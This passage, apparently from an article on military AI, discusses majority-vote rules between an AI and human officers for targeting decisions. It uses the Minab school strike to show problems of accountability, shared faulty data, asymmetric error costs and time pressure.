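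Someone also has to answer for mistakes. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, argues that commanders, analysts and technicians must be accountable for errors such as the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed nearly 200 civilians. If an AI and a tiebreaker outvoted an officer who had correctly identified a school, investigators might struggle to decide who was responsible. A written record of each independent answer would help, and would be clearer evidence than the officer's memory of how the AI's advice had influenced her.

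The Minab strike also points to a problem that a tiebreaker cannot fix, because separate judgments are much less useful when they depend on the same information. RUSI attributes the error to faulty historical data, and according to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, people had checked the target using satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. If two officers and an AI all rely on the same outdated record, they will probably agree, and the rule will accept their answer without consulting anyone else.

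A majority vote also gives mistaken attacks and missed targets equal weight. If the AI and the tiebreaker label a vehicle "military" and the first officer labels it "civilian", the majority label is "military". A commander who considers a mistaken attack nine times as bad as a missed target would want to hold fire. The unit could require all three to agree before it attacks, but then it would miss more real targets.

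Finding a second officer also takes time, which a crew under missile attack may not have. And the rule works only when answers are easy to compare, such as two people's independent labels for the same photograph. Two staffs will almost never write the same plan, so a commander would still have to decide whether to accept the AI's version.
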